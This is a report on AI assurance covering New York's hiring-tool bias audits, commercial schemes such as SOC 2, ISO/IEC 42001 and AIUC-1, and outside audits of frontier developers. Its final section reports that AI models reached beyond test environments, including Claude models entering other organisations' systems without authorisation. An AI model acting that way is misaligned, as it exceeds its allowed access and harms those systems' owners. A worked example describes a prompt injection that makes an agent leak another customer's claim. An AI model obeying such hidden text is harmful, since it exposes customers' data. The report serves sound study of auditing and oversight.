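Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, and selecting one more of the 17 women in that group would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are so erratic, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate,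 so a reader could work out the ratio.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 18 of them could be men.

### What the audit leaves out

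The audit does not have to test whether a tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably get excellent ratios if enough people applied. The auditor also does not have to look at disability, age or religion. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that rejected older applicants, a problem that a New York bias audit would not have had to check for. Auditors may test more than the rule requires, but only if the employer wants the extra work.

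Missing data can also change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women move forward, so women have a ratio of 0.90. The auditor leaves out another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If 60 of them were women, 12 of whom moved forward, and 40 were men, 18 of whom moved forward, the true ratio would be about 0.73. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the New York bias audits they could find and concluded that missing data could often be hiding a breach of the four-fifths rule. The summary must include the number of people the auditor left out for this reason, but that number doesn't show what their ratio would have been.

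The city set no passing score for the audits. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, officials confirmed that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The auditor therefore has a formula but lacks suitable criteria for concluding that a tool is fair.

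### How auditors and employers filled the gaps

The rule and the department's answers also left other parts of the audit open.

| Matter | What the city settled | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions | Each employer judges whether its own use qualifies |
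| Data | The auditor uses records of real applicants, or test data if there are too few | How many records are enough, and what makes good test data |
| Auditor | The auditor may not work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to make, distribute or use the tool | Qualifications; the city does not approve auditors |
| Report | The employer publishes the rates and ratios | The format, and any explanation for job seekers |

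For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 about what happened in practice. Some auditors declined to take part, and the big consulting firms were not doing these audits at the time, so the study may not represent everyone who later entered the market.

The first problem was often whether a client needed an audit at all. Auditors had to help clients decide whether their tool "substantially assisted" a decision, and several auditors thought the definition too open to interpretation. Interviewees who knew how officials had drafted it said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. In public comments on the rule, civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, while industry groups wanted to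 keep it.

Auditors had difficulty getting data because the law applies to employers, but vendors often hold the records. Some vendors resisted sharing them, citing trade secrets or sensitive information. Auditors who got the data had wide freedom in choosing a sample. One told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results", though this auditor, like others, said they would never do so.

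Many employers had not recorded applicants' sex or race. Auditors often inferred these from names, even though the city expressly forbids using inferred data. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are.

Auditors disagreed about how independent they had to be. Some sold clients advice on reducing bias alongside the audit. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors so that they could sell services that prepared companies for an audit. Both said this wider work paid better than the audit, which a client might buy only once a year. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which looks like a clear breach of the rule against auditors who work for the employer.

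By early 2024 auditors had not agreed on a common method, but a few practices had spread:

- Nine of the interviewees mentioned the four-fifths rule as a target they had to address for clients, although Local Law 144 does not refer to it.
- Auditors commonly sold advice, training or legal help as well as audits.
- Vendors commissioned audits of their own tools, which the law allows but does not require, and some of their customers posted the same report.

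Auditors also borrowed from each other and from accounting. One organisation told Groves and colleagues that it followed ISAE 3000 and used draft criteria written by another participant in the study. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a group of practitioners, describes how they derived their criteria from the text of the law and their experience of testing algorithms. By 2025 the audit company Eticas had built software to automate much of the process. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), by its founder and its lead data scientist, reports that this work exposed problems with the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics.

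### A search of 391 employers

Most employers in the city appeared to have posted nothing. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

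Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The search also could not find notices that employers emailed to applicants.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and each of two interviews 30 percent. The second gives the score 30 percent, one interview 40 percent and the other 30 percent. Only the first company needs an audit. An outsider can't see the weights, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge a company's own judgement about whether it needs an audit.

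Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no audit on its website and outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might use one the law doesn't cover, might not know about the law, might have put the report where nobody could find it, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

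There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then decided not to publish the results.

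An employer that expected little enforcement had a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues calculate the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. A company that suspected a bad result could also avoid the audit altogether by giving the tool a little less weight in hiring decisions.

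### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of public agencies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not investigated why.

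The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how the companies had posted the results. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison covers only companies that had at least tried to comply, not those that had posted no audit.

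In its response, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because the department had hardly looked. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of what the department refused to do gives employers reason to expect weaker enforcement.

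The department has become more active in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. This change in the department's general work makes action on hiring tools more likely, but it is not evidence that the department has begun to penalise employers for missing bias audits.

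### What the legal duty achieved

The law created a market for bias audits and made some employers reconsider their tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, even without enforcement. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work had prompted clients to think about using AI responsibly. None of this shows that hiring became fairer, since an employer that drops a biased tool may go back to relying on biased managers, and nobody has to publish those managers' selection rates.

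Vague criteria explain part of the disappointing record. Employers could interpret the scope in their own favour, and auditors could choose convenient data. But auditors also ignored rules that were clear, such as the city's ban on inferred data, so more precise rules would probably not have helped much unless somebody checked the reports. The reports were meant for job seekers, but most could neither find nor understand them, and they had little power over an employer that posted a bad one.

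The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it made bias audits public for the first time. The auditor who called it "the first pancake" argued that later attempts would be better because of this one. The department similarly said it had not set requirements for test data because it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits into an open dataset that other researchers can use to compare tools and auditors. By contrast, hundreds of SOC 2 reports could be compared only after they were leaked. The public reports probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, since employers could withhold bad results, but they also revealed weaknesses in the audits that would have stayed hidden in private reports.

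The city keeps no public archive of the audits, and some employers and auditors replaced old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and saving reports. The department chose 32 companies for its own compliance review from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

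## Commercial AI assurance: who sells it and which criteria they use

New York employers buy bias audits because a law requires them, but many other buyers of AI assurance have no legal duty to buy it. A software company may want a report because a large customer has asked for one, or to win that customer before a rival does. Sellers therefore have considerable freedom over what to check, and three sets of criteria have become prominent. Accountants wrote SOC 2 for cloud services, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents, which are programs that use AI to carry out tasks such as answering customers and issuing refunds.

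### The suppliers

The newest official figures on the British AI assurance market are for 2024. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts about 524 companies with a gross value added of £1.01 billion. Gross value added is the value of what companies produce minus the goods and services they buy from others. BCS, the professional body for computing, reports in *What is AI assurance* that these companies employed around 12,572 people for this work, and that 84 of the companies specialised in AI assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 study. The specialists produced about £360 million of the gross value added, or £4.3 million each, compared with about £1.5 million for each of the other companies.

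The independent market is much smaller than these figures suggest. AI developers supply most AI assurance themselves, according to the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025). DSIT also says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. It forecasts that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year for 11 years.

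The term "third-party" can mislead. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine. They call an auditor that the company hires "second-party", though they accept that the distinction is often unclear in practice. By their definition, most assurance in this market is second-party.

The Big Four accounting firms entered this market cautiously. In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC told Kissin that they were preparing to launch AI assurance services. PwC's British firm was already checking some clients' chatbots for accuracy and their tools for bias. KPMG sells "AI assurance and attestation" against existing frameworks such as SOC and FedRAMP, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

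Smaller accounting firms already sell several kinds of AI assurance. Schellman (2026), an American firm that specialises in technology audits, lists SOC reports, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AI red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, among its services. It also audits companies against AIUC-1. Another accounting firm, Aprio, gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify companies to the international AI governance standard (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026).

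Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises "agreed-upon procedures" reports on AI. The accountant runs tests that the client has agreed to and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. For example, the accountant might report asking a chatbot 500 questions and finding that 461 answers matched an answer key. The reader has to decide whether 92 percent is good enough. Accountants' attestation rules cover this work, but it isn't assurance, which requires a conclusion.

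The remaining suppliers come from several other fields. BABL AI and Eticas are AI specialists that audit hiring software. UL Solutions, a product-safety company, has worked on AI-enabled products, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast. Companies such as Credo AI sell software for managing AI risks and have built AIUC-1 into it.

### The comparison with sustainability reports

Kissin reports that accounting firms hope AI assurance will bring in new revenue, as sustainability assurance did. In both markets, companies want outsiders to believe claims that the outsiders can't easily check, and accountants can offer a familiar name and a general method. A joint paper by the American and Canadian accounting institutes called the profession ideally positioned for AI assurance, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*.

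In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argues that accountants' standards work for many subjects because they govern the assurance process itself. O'Dwyer found that sustainability practitioners relied too much on financial audit methods, which is a reason to doubt her claim.

AI is also harder to audit than a past year's carbon emissions, which don't change during the audit. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may soon replace it. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, told Kissin that no Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. He also pointed to the large potential liabilities if an assured product failed.

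A practitioner can avoid some of this by making a narrower claim, for example that version 4.2 of a chatbot gave wrong answers in under 3 percent of 2,000 test conversations in May. Someone else could repeat that test and should get a similar result. But a buyer would learn little from it about version 5, or about conversations unlike those in the test.

Firms have disagreed about what to call this work. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that her company uses the term "evaluation report" because some places regulate the word "assurance". Kissin found that some products sold as assurance amounted to light-touch advice, or checked only whether an AI system complied with one law.

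### Advice and assurance for the same client

Suppose an accounting firm advises a company to have staff review 20 of its AI agent's refunds each week. The company later hires the same firm to assess its controls. If 20 is too few, the firm must either criticise its own advice or accept a weak control. It might also assess the client leniently to protect a consulting contract worth more than the audit.

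KPMG markets "AI readiness" and assurance together, which Rob Fisher, its head of advisory, described as an integrated approach. KPMG can avoid a conflict by advising some clients and auditing others. Accountants' independence rules limit a firm's ability to audit its own work, and the general rules for management-system certifiers forbid them to consult on a system they certify.

The less formal ties are harder to judge. Under AIUC-1, Schellman offers "certification guidance" as well as independent evidence collection, though the guidance may mean only explaining the process. In August 2026 it presented a webinar with risk3sixty, a consultancy that helps companies prepare for certification. risk3sixty's *AIUC-1 everything you need to get certified* said the session would explain how to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 work for AIUC-1. A consultancy that sends an auditor many clients could gain the same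 influence as the platforms that send startups to SOC 2 auditors, though a joint webinar is not evidence of a lenient audit.

### What each set of criteria covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect people, and review its performance. It can choose from the controls listed in an annex but must explain any it leaves out. A certifier checks that the management system exists and that staff follow it.

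A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems, including what the audit team must know about AI. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check certifiers against such rules. This should keep out certifiers who know nothing about AI, but the certificate still doesn't show that a product has been tested.

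SOC 2 does not yet have AI-specific criteria. An auditor examining an AI vendor uses the ordinary ones, including those on who can access the data and who approves software changes. The examination can still cover AI if it affects something the vendor has promised its customers. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists model reliability, bias and data quality among the things auditors should consider.

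Umesh reports that the AICPA's proposed points of focus on AI, described earlier, would also cover prompt manipulation, disclosure of AI-generated output, and risks from automated decisions. The points would lead auditors to ask about AI more often, but they would remain suggestions.

AIUC-1 is a certification that focuses on the AI agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC tests how the agent responds to attacks, an auditor such as Schellman collects the other evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

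AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify, and with which tools and data. A certificate can rest partly on live attacks, but Zeltser also warns that documents alone can be enough for some controls on safety and social effects.

### One customer-service agent under all three

Suppose the vendor of ClaimSort adds a chat agent for insurers' customers. The agent can answer questions about cover, look up a claim and change the bank account that receives a payment. It handles 8,000 conversations a week and has five faults. The table shows the likely result under each scheme, assuming the SOC 2 report is Type 2 and covers only security.

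| Fault | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A former engineer can still open the stored conversations | Likely to detect it, if the auditor's sample includes the engineer | Could miss it | Might detect it in the annual audit |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded document make the agent reveal another customer's claim | Unlikely to detect it unless the vendor has a control against this | Could find that the vendor had not considered the risk | Likely to detect it if the attack works often |
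| The agent gives wrong answers about cover to 2 percent of English speakers and 9 percent of Spanish speakers | Unlikely to detect it | Could find that the vendor never compared languages | Could detect it if the testers use Spanish |
| In June, staff replace the underlying model without approval or testing | Likely to detect it, if the auditor's sample includes the change | Could detect it at the next visit | Should test the new model in the next quarter |
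| The insurer has told the agent to talk customers out of appealing refused claims | Unlikely to detect it | Could raise it through the impact assessment, which the vendor writes | Could miss it, because the agent is working as intended |

The hidden-instructions attack is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in text that the agent reads. AIUC-1 has the clearest advantage here because someone actually tries the attack. But testing can miss a rare weakness. If the attack works once in 300 attempts on average and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts would find the weakness only about 28 percent of the time, while 900 would find it 95 percent of the time. A large number of tests is therefore useful only if enough of them try the relevant kind of attack.

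More tests in English would not help with the language problem. With a 9 percent error rate in Spanish, fifty Spanish questions would have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.91^50). Even then, a tester would need an answer key that reflects the insurer's policies, and someone would have to decide whether a gap between languages counts as a failure.

Even with quarterly testing, if the vendor replaced the model a week after a test, the agent could hold almost 100,000 conversations before the next test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer could also require that whenever the vendor changes the model, it pays for a new test.

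The instruction to discourage appeals is the hardest fault for these audits to catch, because the agent is doing what its owner, the insurer, wants, no data has leaked, and the insurer benefits. An auditor would need a criterion that protects the insurer's customers from the insurer.

Buying all three would cover more of the faults than buying any one. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to audit for AIUC-1, likewise says the scheme fills a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves, though Sensiba has an interest in selling the newer product.

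### A certifier that also sells insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors pass. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis.

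AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if an agent it certified caused harm. No other certifier described so far has had this incentive. TRUSTe owed nothing to the visitors of a dishonest website it had certified, and a Common Criteria laboratory did not pay when a product it had evaluated failed.

AIUC's incentive to reject weak agents depends on how much it stands to lose by insuring them. Suppose it earns $40,000 from certifying an agent and insures it for $1 million. If passing a weak agent raises the yearly chance of a full payout from 1 to 3 percent, the extra expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the fee. With $5 million of insurance, the extra expected loss would be $100,000. But AIUC would lose nothing directly on a vendor that bought only the certificate, and little if it passed most of the risk to other insurers.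 It would also have no financial reason to test for harms that its policies exclude.

Accreditation is another weakness of AIUC-1, because AIUC approves its own auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers answer to an outside accreditation body, and the AICPA sets the rules for SOC 2. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, asked who audits the AI auditors when she discussed a White House agreement with AI developers in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article (Desai, 2026). Schellman is itself an AIUC-1 auditor approved by AIUC.

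Zeltser recommends treating the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, then checking which agent, model version and tools the audit covered. This advice seems right for a buyer with technical staff. A buyer that only checks that a certificate exists would be in the same position as someone looking at a privacy seal.

### How AIUC-1 gained support in 2026

Schellman became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 on 3 February 2026, and Desai called it "the reference standard for AI agents" the same day. According to the announcement, more than 60 corporate security leaders belonged to the consortium that develops it. The consortium gave AIUC some potential customers' views on what to test, but it was too early to say that the market had adopted the scheme.

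In May, Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accounting firms, announced that its agents had passed an AIUC-1 audit by Schellman. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a technical contributor to AIUC-1, began allowing certified companies to display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where many buyers look up suppliers' security credentials. The alliance had earlier endorsed SOC 2 when the AICPA was an affiliate member, so this is the second time it has backed an audit that one of its partners sells.

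In August, KPMG (2026) announced the first AIUC-1 certification for a Big Four firm. It covers one product, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 tests, including prompt injection and attempts to provoke false answers. KPMG told CFO Dive that testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG also said it would join the consortium, which by then had more than 250 members. AIUC's co-founder spoke of "a broader assurance relationship". KPMG was therefore a customer of the scheme, would help shape its criteria, and might later earn fees from related work.

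In October, the AICPA, KPMG's professional body, became a business partner of AIUC. The two organizations announced a joint "assurance certification" that they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

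The partnership could spread AIUC-1 quickly. Many purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2, so a vendor could sell the combined product as an extension of it, much as SOC 2 built on SAS 70. The AICPA's support may also make AIUC's criteria look more official, although practitioners should still assess them as one company's proprietary criteria.

These endorsements show that AIUC has recruited influential partners, but not that certified agents leak less data or give fewer wrong answers than others. Many of the partners also gain from the scheme's success. AIUC-1 is not yet clearly a de facto standard. KPMG's announcement names customers including Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, but Zeltser treats buyer demand as a possibility that would justify the cost of AIUC-1, whereas he takes buyer demand for SOC 2 for granted.

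### Standards from British and European authorities

The British government has tried to improve the market without making AI audits compulsory. DSIT's 2025 roadmap considered several ways to raise quality, including certifying particular processes, such as risk assessments or bias audits. According to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*, common processes could make results more consistent, but they could also shut out small firms that can't afford to follow them.

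Another possibility was for the national accreditation service to accredit assurance firms by checking whether they are competent and impartial. But an official can't confirm that a firm tests AI agents properly until someone has decided what a proper test is, and both the government and the firms it wanted to supervise had few standards to use.

In June 2026 an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS and supported by DSIT, began work on professionalising the field. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). This may give practitioners more workable rules, but it also gives companies that will be audited a chance to soften those rules. DSIT's roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, so later ministers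 may not follow all of it.

BCS notes that the government promotes assurance both as a safety measure and as a way to build an industry. These aims can support each other if buyers value careful work, but they can also conflict, since a rule that put weak firms out of business would improve safety but shrink the industry.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies whose AI has "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for meeting those duties. Once the Commission formally recognises one of these "harmonised" standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company that presumption.

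Work on the standards ran late. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to delay these duties until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AIUC had launched its criteria before that proposal.

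Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, told the Journal of Accountancy that Europe's rules had a good chance of becoming the de facto standard. Supkis Cheek expected that, if the United States didn't soon write its own standards, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies would become best practice. AIUC-1, which covers one technology, fits the second prediction. Both predictions could come true, because the European duties don't apply to much of the market.

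Ordinary AI customer-service agents would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Their owners must tell people they are dealing with AI, but don't have to meet the accuracy and risk-management duties that apply to hiring software. Even for most high-risk uses, the Act lets companies assess their own products without hiring an outside certifier. Harmonised standards may therefore provide good criteria without creating much demand for independent audits.

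### Whether a profession would help

*Going pro?*, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. Lara Groves, who also led the interviews with New York's bias auditors, and her colleagues asked them what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession, with training, shared methods and a code of conduct.

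The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience in managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is necessary and who should certify practitioners. In a hiring audit, a lawyer could miss something important without experience testing models, as could an engineer who hasn't read the discrimination statutes, but few people are expert in both fields.

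Some interviewees wanted standards to clarify what an assurance provider should examine, while others found that standards limited the examination in practice. For example, if a standard lists ten kinds of attack on an AI agent, a client can insist on all ten, which stops a cheap auditor from trying only three. But the list also gives a good auditor less reason to try a new, eleventh kind, particularly if the fee is fixed.

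Groves and colleagues suggest a modular qualification in which every practitioner would learn general skills such as risk management, then specialise in a field such as finance or social media. They also recommend standards for particular systems and uses alongside general ones, which is sensible because testing a chatbot has little in common with testing a medical scanner. But they warn that certifying practitioners will not solve every problem. Qualified accountants, for example, missed the Equity Funding fraud.

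A professional body could compare several audits by the same firm, as the AICPA now plans to do for SOC 2, and publish the results. A group of competing firms can't do this. Without such checks, a practitioner's certificate would be better evidence of their training than of the quality of their last audit.

### Market pressure, mandates and liability

Groves and colleagues found that interviewees expected both regulation and market demand to drive the field. With governments in Britain and the United States moving towards deregulation in 2025, the researchers saw purchasing as one way to encourage companies to use assurance. If a hospital refuses to buy AI without a suitable audit, a vendor has a reason to pay for one even where the law doesn't require it.

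Speed is the best argument for leaving AI assurance to the market. AIUC was selling a test for prompt injection before the AICPA had proposed a point of focus on it. Involving insurers also has a precedent. UL Solutions grew out of an electrical testing laboratory that fire insurers helped to fund in the 1890s, and those insurers had good reason to want accurate tests because they paid for fire damage.

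Business customers can also run their own tests on AI agents. An insurer can ask an agent a thousand awkward questions before buying it and repeat the test after every update. Like the browser makers, it then does not depend on audits alone. The 250 security leaders in AIUC's consortium could make the scheme much stricter if they shared their own test results and refused certificates that did not match them.

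Buyers care most about harms that cost them money. An insurer has a strong reason to demand tests for data leaks, because a leak could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. It has less reason to test whether an AI agent wrongly tells people they have no cover, because each such error may save it a payout. The people harmed did not choose the agent and will probably never see the audit. In such cases, audits could become rigorous and still leave out the most important criterion.

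Voluntary assurance also lets a vendor that expects its product to fail decline the audit or certify a different agent. Calls for compulsory assessment have grown as a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

A mandate would make reluctant companies buy audits, but the compulsory audits in Gujarat and New York were often poor. If an AI mandate let vendors choose their auditors and nobody re-checked the audits, it would probably increase the number of audits more than their quality.

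Liability might improve quality by making careless auditors pay. Suppose an auditor charges $40,000 and thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that an error will lead to a $25 million claim. The expected cost of the claim is $50,000, which exceeds the fee even before the cost of doing the audit. The auditor could test more thoroughly to reduce the risk and charge a higher fee. It could also write a narrower conclusion, limit its liability in the contract, or turn the client away.

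Morgan's comments about EY suggest that some firms would hold back, at least at first. If careful firms withdrew while firms with few assets stayed, liability could lower the average quality of audits. Compulsory insurance for auditors would reduce that danger if insurers could tell good audits from bad ones.

Holding the company that uses the agent liable may work better. If an insurer had to compensate every customer its agent misled about cover, wrong refusals would no longer save it money. It would have a reason to pay for tests in Spanish as well as English, and to choose an auditor likely to find the mistakes. This would still depend on customers discovering that the agent was wrong, which is hard when their own insurer has just told them they have no claim.

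## Outside auditors for frontier AI developers

An insurer can test a chat agent with a thousand difficult questions before buying it, but it can't see how the developer trained the underlying model or whether the model tried to break into other systems during training. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold nearly all of this evidence and have done most of the checking themselves. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's network or grow a pathogen can also harm many people who never bought anything from its developer.

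In September 2026 six companies promised the US government that they would bring in outside auditors. No one had yet agreed what such an audit should involve.

### Four commitments without enforcement

President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is two pages long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments, which the companies call "layers of controls and audits":

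- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
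- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The White House now lists the company as SpaceX.

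In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the hacking clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. COSO's framework took a similar route, but companies had used it for a decade before the SEC accepted it.

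A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. An AI company that advertised an audit it never had might face a deception charge from the FTC, as TRUSTe did over its missed reviews. However, when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the FTC. A deception case also wouldn't address a weak audit that the company described accurately.

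### Auditors first, standards later

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
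| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards those auditors might apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so even if every company met every deadline, six board committees could meet in January to review compliance without having received any findings from an outside auditor.

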